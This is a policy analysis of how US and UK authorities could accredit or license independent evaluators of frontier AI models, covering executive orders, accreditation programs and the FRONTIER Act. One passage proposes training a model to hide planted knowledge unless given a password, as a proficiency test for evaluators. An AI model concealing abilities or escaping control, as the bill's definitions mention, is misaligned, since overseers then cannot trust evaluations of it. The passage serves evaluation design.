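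CAISSI could probably run a more systematic scheme without new legislation if evaluators joined voluntarily, since NIST has long run an accreditation program for testing laboratories. So far CAISSI has chosen to work through guidance. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft document, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's performance at a task, such as planning an attack. Larkmoor, the imaginary testing firm, could cite the final document to show that its methods were sound, but the document would not be a certification that Larkmoor had followed it.

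### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed a White House ceremony for a similar order over concerns about the policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with cybersecurity. Section 3 contains the provisions on testing frontier models.

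Section 3 puts the departments of Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security in charge, with Defense acting through the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI. An earlier draft had the lead agencies consult NIST's director directly, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CAISI's own mission gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, so the order in effect leaves it with unclassified testing and gives the NSA the classified work.

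Under section 3(a), the lead departments develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good models are at hacking and related tasks. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models," a term the order does not define. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it can usually comment on federal standards. The firm also thinks foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

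Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things. It can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on agreed confidentiality and intellectual property terms. It can also work with the government to select "trusted partners," such as critical infrastructure operators, that will get the model early.

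BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30 days but sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still meet its terms. The 30 days run before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release that most press accounts describe. Earlier access is better for the government because a serious flaw is easier to fix before anyone outside the company has the model.

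Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, which a presidential order could not have created without a statute anyway. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or cancel powers that agencies hold under other acts, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an evaluator left out of the scheme could not sue under it.

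The order comes closest to vetting outsiders in the selection of trusted partners, but it sets no criteria for choosing them. A trusted partner receives a model to protect its own systems or other people's, and does not judge the developer. Still, the status gives an organization early access to the most capable models, which many evaluators lack. Ropes & Gray expects the selection to affect competition because some companies will get new capabilities before their rivals.

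In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers as third-party assessors of the government's evaluation standards, and that NIST publish qualifications for trusted partners. Its main criticism of the current arrangement is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The suggested assessors, which include MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already work under government contracts and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

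The departments could probably adopt most of this without Congress, because it concerns how the government checks its own work and spends its contract money. But an outside evaluator needs more than independence from developers. A research center that depends on Pentagon contracts may find it awkward to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. Like the NSA, it would also have access only to the models that developers chose to submit.

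### The framework that nobody published

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went over the current draft in Washington on August 4 with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House said it had no plans to release the framework, so only companies that might take part would know the terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy baffling and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

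There may be a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a public test of hacking ability would help people cheat on it or learn from it, but that reason does not apply to the procedure. Without the procedure's text, outside evaluators cannot find out whether they could serve as trusted partners or whether agencies may share models with contractors. Secrecy also limits the framework's legal force. Under US administrative law, an agency generally cannot hold people to a rule it should have published but did not, unless they had actual notice of it.

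Even so, participants may feel they have little choice. Ropes & Gray predicted in June that a voluntary scheme with wide participation could become an expectation that companies ignore at their own risk. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, and both apparently complied, which suggests that the scheme had become such an expectation within four months.

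### Who may audit under the September 29 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page agreement between Trump and the heads of six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control it calls for. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should then assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

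The accord does not otherwise specify who may do the external audit, and it does not assign any public body to approve auditors. TechSpot interprets it to mean that companies can choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty because the two jobs require different skills. An auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator tests what the model does.

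Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also objects to this gap. It argues that rules would protect the public, and protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. The writer has the same commercial interest in entry standards as Desai, the audit executive who objected in November, but the worry about prices is reasonable. A developer that must hire somebody by a deadline, and need not publish the result, has little reason to pay for a thorough job.

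The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the audited firms may end up writing the rules for their auditors. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing them in the meantime. Trump told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody come in and "get into these models." He left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that could deal with bad actors, although it is the agency best placed to act if a company deceived its customers about an audit.

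A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it agreed on dates with the six companies. According to Stan, by January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors must be in place a month earlier, so they may start work before the company has adopted the standards they are supposed to check.

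Nothing in CAISSI's legal position prevents it from publishing an opinion on which auditors are competent, but a weak opinion would not help companies much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

### Compulsion under other laws

Other federal agencies have powers they can use against an unwilling developer. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports and to inspect records, premises and property where necessary to carry out the act. A person who willfully refuses can face a fine or up to a year in prison.

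The order used section 705 to require reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights, and the results of any red-team tests. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Trump rescinded the order.

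The requirement was a limited form of compulsion. A company had to report the tests it had run, but it could choose its testers and did not have to let the government run its own tests. Critics argued that the act did not support even this much, because Congress meant section 705 for surveys of defense suppliers, not continuous supervision of a commercial technology. The requirement was rescinded before a court had ruled on that argument. A future president could revive the requirement, and the words "premises" and "property" might even support a demand to inspect a model. The critics' objection would be stronger against such a demand, and most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

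Export law has had more effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government required Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Forlini reports that the government did this by placing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took both off the market, and that it then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

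The statute behind this was presumably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorizes the Commerce Department to require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can impose the requirement on a single company by letter. One reason an export rule could affect American customers is that, under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A company that cannot check the nationality of every user may have to stop serving everyone.

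An export control forbids a transaction until the government is satisfied. It does not order a developer to submit to testing, but the government can ask for a test before it lifts the restriction. Although this comes close to the preclearance that section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 disclaims, it does not legally contradict the order, because the authority comes from a different law. The developer has few ways to resist, since Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review.

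Export law could even bring an outside monitor into the company. After the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE broke export rules, its 2018 settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security required it to pay for a team of compliance coordinators who were selected by the bureau and answered to it. Nothing similar has happened to an AI developer. ZTE had broken the law and faced a ban that would have ruined it, whereas Anthropic had apparently done nothing illegal. Still, the case is an American example of a government agency choosing a monitor that a company had to admit.

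This would be a poor basis for regular testing. The government has to show a connection to exports and national security, which is easier for hacking ability than for a model's tendency to deceive its users. The threat is also strongest when a developer wants to sell a model, but Apollo Research is concerned with models that a company still uses only internally. The bureau decides case by case, so an evaluator has no way to apply for a role.

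### Two proposals in Congress

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law. Roll Call reports that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, double the center's 2026 appropriation. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire.

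The debate that Roll Call describes was about money and staff. The article mentions no power to order a developer to submit a model or to approve evaluators, and the committee's other NIST bills that day also created voluntary programs, such as one to track flaws in AI systems. Codification would still prevent a commerce secretary from closing the center at will, and a president could give it a secondary name but not replace the official one. On the four questions, the bill would change what created the body but would probably leave its powers over evaluators and developers unchanged.

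The other proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. When the Congressional Research Service described it in July, its sponsors had circulated a discussion draft for comment but had not formally introduced it. The draft would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment and provide for security testing of frontier models. It appears to be the bipartisan proposal by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that Roll Call mentions. That proposal would codify the center, add provisions on frontier model safety, and override many state AI laws.

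Any power over evaluators would probably be in the assessment provisions, because a law that requires an assessment has to settle who may perform it and what happens if the developer refuses. These details are especially important here because the federal law could replace state requirements. California already requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If Congress overrode that law and replaced it with voluntary testing, developers would have fewer legal duties, even though the center would have a firmer legal basis.

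Neither proposal has become law. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House's earlier work on AI obsolete. If the current Congress does not enact the codification bill before it ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse despite the unanimous vote, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The same deadline applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would create the licenses for outside evaluators that CAISSI has no power to issue.

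## Existing accreditation schemes for testing laboratories

CAISI cannot license evaluators, but a government can accredit them without licensing power. NIST has accredited private testing laboratories since the 1970s, and Britain's national accreditation body does similar work. If these bodies could accredit AI evaluators, governments could start vetting evaluators without waiting for new legislation.

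The law seems to allow this in both countries, but there are practical difficulties. Accreditors would have little agreed science to check an evaluator against, and a certificate has little effect until a law or a large customer requires one.

### How a laboratory gets accredited

Accreditors judge most testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers impartiality, staff competence, equipment, choice of methods and record-keeping. Accreditation applies only to a specific list of tests, called the scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water may not be accredited to test for bacteria.

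The steps vary little between countries. Under the American rules, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program*, the water laboratory would go through roughly the following steps.

The laboratory applies for accreditation, pays a fee and sends in its management documents. It may test with a published method or its own. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to validate any method of its own, which means showing by experiment that the method measures what it should and how large the error may be.

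The accreditor then sends an assessor who knows the field. The assessor reads training records, examines equipment and past reports, and watches the staff run tests, using a checklist so that every laboratory gets comparable treatment. The laboratory has 30 days to correct any failings or submit a plan to do so. If the failings are serious, it may have to pay for a second visit.

The laboratory must also pass proficiency tests. Typically, an organizer sends several laboratories samples from a batch of water whose lead content it knows and compares their results. Under NIST's rules, a laboratory fails if it skips a round or gets unacceptable results on a reference material whose properties NIST knows. It loses its accreditation, at least temporarily, if it does not resolve the problem.

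A laboratory's first NIST accreditation lasts a year. Assessors return during the first renewal year and every two years after that, and NIST can send them unannounced between those visits. If NIST proposes to revoke an accreditation, the laboratory has 30 days to appeal to NIST's director. If it appeals, the revocation does not take effect until the director decides. A laboratory that loses its accreditation must remove the program's logo from its reports and advertising, but NIST's rules do not prohibit it from testing water.

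Accreditors mostly check one another. NIST revised its rules in 2020 to comply with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, according to its *Amendment of 15 CFR 285*. Teams from foreign accreditation bodies examine an accreditor's work, and accreditors that pass recognize one another's certificates, so a buyer in Japan can rely on a test report from the United States. These reviews would provide less reassurance about AI evaluation at first, because the visiting team would probably have no more experience of judging AI evaluators than the accreditor it was examining.

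### Adding a field to NIST's program

NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) divides its work into fields and sets technical requirements for each. NIST must create a field if Congress orders it to. Private organizations and government agencies can also request one. The head of NVLAP then consults interested parties, through public workshops or other means, and creates the field if there is a need for it.

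Anthropic, METR, a small testing firm or CAISI could ask NIST to accredit AI evaluators, but the rules set no deadline for an answer. The head of NVLAP, NIST's laboratory accreditation program, can also end accreditation in a field that is no longer needed, after publishing a notice with the reasons. A field created by request is therefore less secure than one that Congress ordered.

The regulation cites the NIST Act as its authority. NIST has run the scheme for half a century, which is strong evidence that a general mandate to develop tests and standards can support an accreditation scheme. Private accreditors in the United States could already accredit AI evaluators without asking NIST, although developers and Congress would probably take a NIST scheme more seriously.

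### Encryption products and a purchasing rule

Among NVLAP's fields, the closest match to AI testing may be the testing of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Since 1995, NIST and its Canadian counterpart have jointly run a program to validate these products. A manufacturer chooses and pays a private laboratory that NVLAP has accredited. The laboratory tests the product against a federal standard, FIPS 140, and sends its report to the two governments, whose staff review it and decide whether to issue a certificate.

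NIST publishes very specific instructions for the checks that laboratories must carry out. In many of the checks on encryption algorithms, the laboratory feeds in an agreed input and sees whether the product returns the known correct output. Two competent laboratories should therefore reach the same result.

The accreditation matters because US federal agencies must use validated products when they rely on encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information. In 2002 Congress ended the power of agency heads to waive such standards. Manufacturers with no interest in government customers can ignore the system, but many seek validation anyway, partly because banks and other private buyers now ask for the same certificate.

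The president has fairly wide control over federal purchasing, so a similar rule for frontier models might not need a new statute, though contractors could challenge it in court. The rule would not cover models that developers keep for their own use. The encryption program also shows that accrediting private laboratories does not remove the need for government experts. Manufacturers have at times waited more than a year for officials to review reports from laboratories that NIST had already approved.

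### Voting machines and a commission's vote

Congress wrote the accreditation process for voting machine laboratories into law. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and made it responsible for having accredited laboratories test voting systems. The U.S. Code's *Process for adoption* and the provisions after it divide the work between two agencies. NIST's director evaluates independent, non-federal laboratories and sends the commission a list of those it should accredit. The commissioners then vote, and they may accredit a laboratory that NIST left off the list if they publish an explanation. NIST continues to monitor the laboratories and can recommend revoking an accreditation, which also requires a commission vote.

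The arrangement is appealing for AI because a technical body that does not want to regulate could assess evaluators' competence, while a separate body made the accreditation decision and handled complaints. CAISI could fill NIST's role.

Requiring a commission vote can also be a weakness. The commission had too few members to vote between December 2010 and January 2015, so it could not accredit a new laboratory even if NIST recommended one.

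The program was slow to start. According to NIST's *Laboratory Accreditation*, the agency announced it in June 2004, about 20 months after the act became law, and invited applications in June 2005. NIST planned to begin evaluating the first applicants around September 15, 2005, nearly three years after the act, even though the field already had federal test standards. NIST might move faster for AI if Congress or the White House pressed it, but it would have to write more of the requirements from scratch.

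Two early cases show that accreditors can catch unreliable laboratories. In 2006 the commission refused interim accreditation to Ciber, then the largest tester of American voting machines, because the company was not following its own quality procedures and could not show that it had run all the required tests. The public found out only in January 2007, from *The New York Times*. In October 2008 NIST suspended the accreditation of another laboratory, SysTest, over poorly documented test methods and unqualified staff. In both cases officials found reasons to distrust the laboratory's reports by examining how it worked, without needing to know whether a particular voting machine was safe, which is encouraging for AI.

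The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratories (VSTL)* (2025) lists only two accredited laboratories. Laboratories join the program voluntarily but must follow its procedures once they do. Federal law does not require states to use machines that these laboratories have tested. The program has influence because many states require the testing under their own laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* explains, and manufacturers that skip it cannot sell in those states. California or New York could similarly require AI developers to use NIST-accredited evaluators, unless Congress overrode state AI laws.

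### UKAS and the CHECK scheme

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is a private non-profit company that the Accreditation Regulations 2009 appoint as Britain's sole national accreditation body. The regulations implemented a 2008 EU regulation that required each member state to have a single such body, and Britain kept the arrangement after leaving the EU. UKAS charges the organizations it assesses.

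Under the 2008 regulation, an accreditor judges an organization against international standards and any additional requirements for its sector. AISI could therefore write requirements for AI evaluators, and UKAS could assess firms against them, without a new act. UKAS has no general power over firms that do not apply for accreditation. Its certificates have legal consequences only where another law refers to them. Some European product laws do this when governments choose notified bodies, the private firms that approve products.

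Under Britain's CHECK scheme, the NCSC, rather than UKAS, approves private companies to carry out penetration tests. In these tests, testers attack a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The companies must employ qualified testers with security clearance and meet the NCSC's rules on how to test and report. No act of Parliament sets up CHECK, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which has a statutory function of advising on the protection of information. The scheme has value because public bodies hire CHECK companies to test sensitive systems.

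AISI could set up a scheme like CHECK more quickly than it could arrange accreditation through UKAS. It would judge a firm's testers itself, as the NCSC does, and could change its criteria when the models changed. But AISI also tests models and hires contractors, so a firm it rejected might reasonably wonder whether AISI was protecting its own position. UKAS would not have that conflict of interest.

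A company with CHECK approval still needs the owner's permission to test a system, because accessing a computer without authority is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

### Britain postpones accreditation

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) considered three ways to improve the AI assurance market, which it put at more than 524 firms and about £1 billion a year. The government could certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes that firms use, such as a bias audit, or accredit the firms. It chose to start with individuals and concluded that the market was not mature enough for the other two.

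The UK government's concerns about accrediting AI assurance firms also apply to frontier evaluators. Assurance firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and few technical standards exist for an accreditor to use. The government also worried that certifying a process could imply a consensus that does not exist, and that firms would find it harder to change a certified method as practice improved. Cost and delay were further concerns. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and the price deterred many firms from applying.

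The government did see a near-term use for accreditation, though an indirect one. UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit companies that certify AI management systems against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. An AI management system is an organization's policies and procedures for handling AI. UKAS names Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, in connection with the first group of these certifiers, and 12 more were applying in the second. A developer with such a certificate has shown an outsider that it has a system for managing risk, but the certifier has not tested whether the developer's newest model can help somebody make a weapon.

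The roadmap has led to work on professional standards and measurement. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the trade association techUK reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on professional certification. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, lead on measurement. The measurement work may matter most for accreditation, because accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 depends on already having a way to measure what is being tested.

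Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UKAS certify firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, reviving the option that ministers postponed. The proposal avoids part of the ministers' objection by starting with a narrow group of services, for which the government is often the buyer and can set requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, to become the industry standard. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Common software would help an accreditor by removing one reason that two firms running the same test might get different results.

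UKAS normally accredits organizations that test or certify, and does not itself certify companies. The proposal leaves open whether UKAS would accredit the AI testing firms directly under ISO/IEC 17025 or accredit a certifier that then judges them. Direct accreditation is simpler, but UKAS would have to find assessors who understand frontier models. AISI's staff would be the natural candidates, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching them.

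### An American clearinghouse

Accreditation leaves developers free to choose and pay their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes changing both arrangements through a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees, which would fund the audits and help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign each of these developers an auditor, so auditors would not have to worry about losing a client over an unfavorable finding.

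There is good evidence for this idea from pollution auditing. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported far more accurately, and their factories cut pollution. Because the regulator made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much assignment would achieve without rechecking. Rechecking an AI evaluation is also harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney.

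The Federation of American Scientists' comparison with company accounts points to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as the legal model. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. It is a non-profit corporation that registers accounting firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules, standards and budget, as NTIA's *Financial Assurance* describes. Public companies must be audited, and only firms registered with the board may audit them.

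The AI clearinghouse would not have that force if joining were voluntary. A developer that expected a hard audit could stay out and hire another auditor, which the September accord allows. The clearinghouse would probably attract developers already willing to accept a strict auditor, at least until buyers, insurers or a law required its reports.

The plan needs more from Congress than authority over unwilling developers. Federal law bars an agency from setting up a corporation to act for it without specific authorization, and agencies generally must pay money they receive into the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep it. NIST can charge laboratories for accreditation, but collecting money from developers and distributing it to auditors would be a different activity. The Federation of American Scientists also argues that Congress should make sure federal agencies can still oversee private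 auditors, because two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced the agencies' independence and expertise.

NIST could accredit AI auditors now, and the clearinghouse could take over accreditation later. Assigning auditors without a statute would be harder, because each developer would have to agree to accept whichever auditor it was assigned.

### A biological evaluator applies

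Larkmoor, the imaginary biological testing firm, would have trouble from the first step if it applied under ISO/IEC 17025 today.

Larkmoor would have to define its scope. "Dangerous biological capability" is too vague, because Larkmoor might ask a model written questions about virology, give it a laboratory planning task, or compare beginners who use the model with beginners who have only the internet. These tests measure different things, since a model may answer exam questions well and still give a beginner little practical help in the laboratory.

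Next, Larkmoor would need documented methods. None of the three has an agreed published method, and official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge." NIST says its draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027, so the final version will come later.

ISO/IEC 17025 would let Larkmoor use its own methods if it could validate them. The direct way to do that would be to test whether people who score well with the model's help can grow a dangerous virus, and nobody should run that experiment. Larkmoor could use a harmless virus instead, but it would then have to argue that the results carry over to dangerous ones.

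The standard also requires a laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its results. A water laboratory can say that its figure for lead is probably within a few percent of the truth. If a model scores poorly on Larkmoor's test, the model may lack the knowledge or have refused to answer, or Larkmoor may have prompted it badly. The score is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, and Larkmoor cannot easily say how much more it can do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists unreported uncertainty among the signs that frontier assessment has no settled science.

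The assessor's visit would be easier to arrange in principle, since an assessor need not be a full-time official. NIST hires contractors for its voting-machine field who work about one week a year. But an assessor for Larkmoor would need to understand virology and how to test language models, and would probably need clearance to see the questions. Many qualified people work for developers or for Larkmoor's competitors.

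The gap is widest in proficiency testing. The organizer needs a sample with a known answer, such as water containing a known amount of lead. The equivalent here would be a model whose dangerous knowledge had already been measured by a better method, and no such model seems to exist. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark covers chemistry, not biology. In July, NIST started a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see, and one of its first tasks concerns genomics, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). But that task is about image analysis, and the program scores models, not the laboratories that test them.

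Researchers could probably make a substitute, since they already know how to train a model to conceal an ability unless the prompt contains a password. An accreditor could teach a model facts about an invented organism, train it to hide them, and give copies to several evaluators. The accreditor would know what the model had learned, so it could see which evaluators found the facts, and nobody would learn anything dangerous. This would measure an evaluator's skill at drawing out hidden knowledge, which is a useful part of Larkmoor's work but not all of it.

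Surveillance every two years would also be slow for a field in which the leading models change every few months. Accreditors can partly address this by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within agreed limits without seeking approval each time. The accreditor must then trust the laboratory's own process for validating changes, which is the hardest part of Larkmoor's work to judge.

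### Accrediting conduct before methods

Supporters of early accreditation can reply that an accreditor can check an evaluator's conduct before the science is settled. It can check who owns the firm, who pays it, whether the staff have the qualifications they claim, and whether the firm keeps its records and can handle hazardous material safely. Desai suggests that assessors disclose commercial relationships before work starts, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. An accreditor could verify all of this now, and a check on ownership would have revealed Meta's stake in Scale AI.

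An evaluator that spends weeks inside a company, reading documents and questioning staff, resembles an inspector more than a water-testing laboratory. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, may therefore suit this approach better than a laboratory standard. Inspection bodies often base their conclusions on professional judgment instead of a fixed measurement, and the standard classifies them by how independent they are of what they inspect.

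The Ciber and SysTest cases support the reply, since the accreditors found serious faults by examining procedures. Forensic science shows the reply's limits, because a well-run laboratory can carefully follow an invalid method. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that bite-mark comparison and some other courtroom methods lacked scientific support, and that accreditation and good professional practice could not make up for that.

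Readers may take a certificate of an AI evaluator's honest conduct as a guarantee of its findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that people disagree even about the key risks, and that evaluations often fail to measure what they are meant to. A narrow certificate that covers independence, security and record-keeping, and states that it does not cover the validity of any test, still seems worth having. It would help a developer or a board committee rule out the worst evaluators, and the accreditor could add particular tests to the scope as the science improved.

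Larkmoor could earn such a certificate and still get no reply from the developer. The UK government found that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need because their clients worry about trade secrets and security. It plans guidelines on what clients should share. It also cites a pilot by AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined of secure computing environments, which let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing everything to the other. These measures and a certificate would weaken the developer's argument that Larkmoor could not be trusted with the model, but they would not oblige the developer to answer.

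The six companies that signed the September accord could change this themselves by promising to hire only accredited auditors. No accreditor could set up a scheme before their December 31 deadline, but the companies could make the promise for later audits. Each company would still choose its auditor from the accredited firms, and perhaps none would choose Larkmoor.

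## The US bill to license independent verification organizations

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a federal license for a new kind of private assessor, the independent verification organization (IVO). It would also require the largest AI developers to hire an IVO and give it access to their unredacted records. Neither CAISI nor AISI can currently issue such licenses or impose such requirements.

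Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill to codify CAISI, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members joined him, for a total of three sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee has jurisdiction over parts of it. Committee approval would not guarantee a floor vote. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it after January 3 in a House that Democrats control.

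In September OpenAI backed parts of the bill, the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called an earlier draft "net-negative as written" but the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes both remarks in an essay urging the House to pass the new bill.

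### Who would issue the licenses

The earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, would have given CAISI authority to license IVOs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also have established CAISI in statute and given it special hiring powers.

Under the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules, grant and revoke licenses, and receive developers' incident reports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official. The bill does not mention CAISI or NIST.

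It is unclear what CAISI would do if the bill became law. The center would report to one under secretary of commerce, the director of NIST, while another licensed evaluators. The commerce secretary could bring the two together by lending the center's staff to the new office or by appointing the center's head as the new under secretary. If the secretary left the center where it is, the licensing office would start work without the government's most experienced civilian testers.

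The bill's licensing rules must set minimum requirements for assessments that take existing best practices into account, and CAISI's testing guidance would be an obvious source. Panels of outside experts could also include the center's staff. But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to consult the center, whereas Congress gave NIST a formal role in the voting-machine program.

King defends the separation, arguing that the government can benefit from CAISI's expertise without making it a regulator. In his view, the center could supply methods that both government and industry respect while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. British ministers kept AISI out of regulation for a similar reason. King's argument is reasonable, but it depends on the licensing office using the center's methods.

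### Getting a license and losing it

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue licensing rules after public notice and comment. The rules would have to cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue. IVOs would also have to audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the AI industry.

An applicant would submit a plan that describes:

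- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer
- how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and the subcontractors'

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, could advise on granting and revoking licenses.

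The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk.

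The Under Secretary must revoke a license if the plan was misleading or if the IVO departs from it in a way that impairs its work, loses its independence, uses obsolete methods, or breaches its other duties. The most unusual ground is that a model the IVO verified falls short of acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

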